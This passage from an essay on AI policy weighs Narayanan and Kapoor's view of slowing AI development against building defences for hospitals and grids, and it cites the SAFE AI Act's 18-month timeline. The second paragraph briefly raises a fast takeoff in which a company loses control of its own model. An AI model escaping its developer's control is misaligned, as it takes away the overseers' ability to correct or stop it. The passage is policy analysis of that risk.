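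Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and admit that the American government is bad at the coordinated work that resilience requires. They also think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. So they could support a short delay for the hospitals in the earlier example. They disagree with supporters of pacing about restrictions that last longer or bind every developer.

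Their case is strongest for misuse, where a restriction can achieve little more than a few months' delay, while better defences keep working afterwards. It is weaker for a fast takeoff, because defending a hospital, for example, does little to stop a company from losing control of its own model. Slowing development could help with that, but it too depends on a competent government. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than any of the measured gaps between closed and open-weight models.
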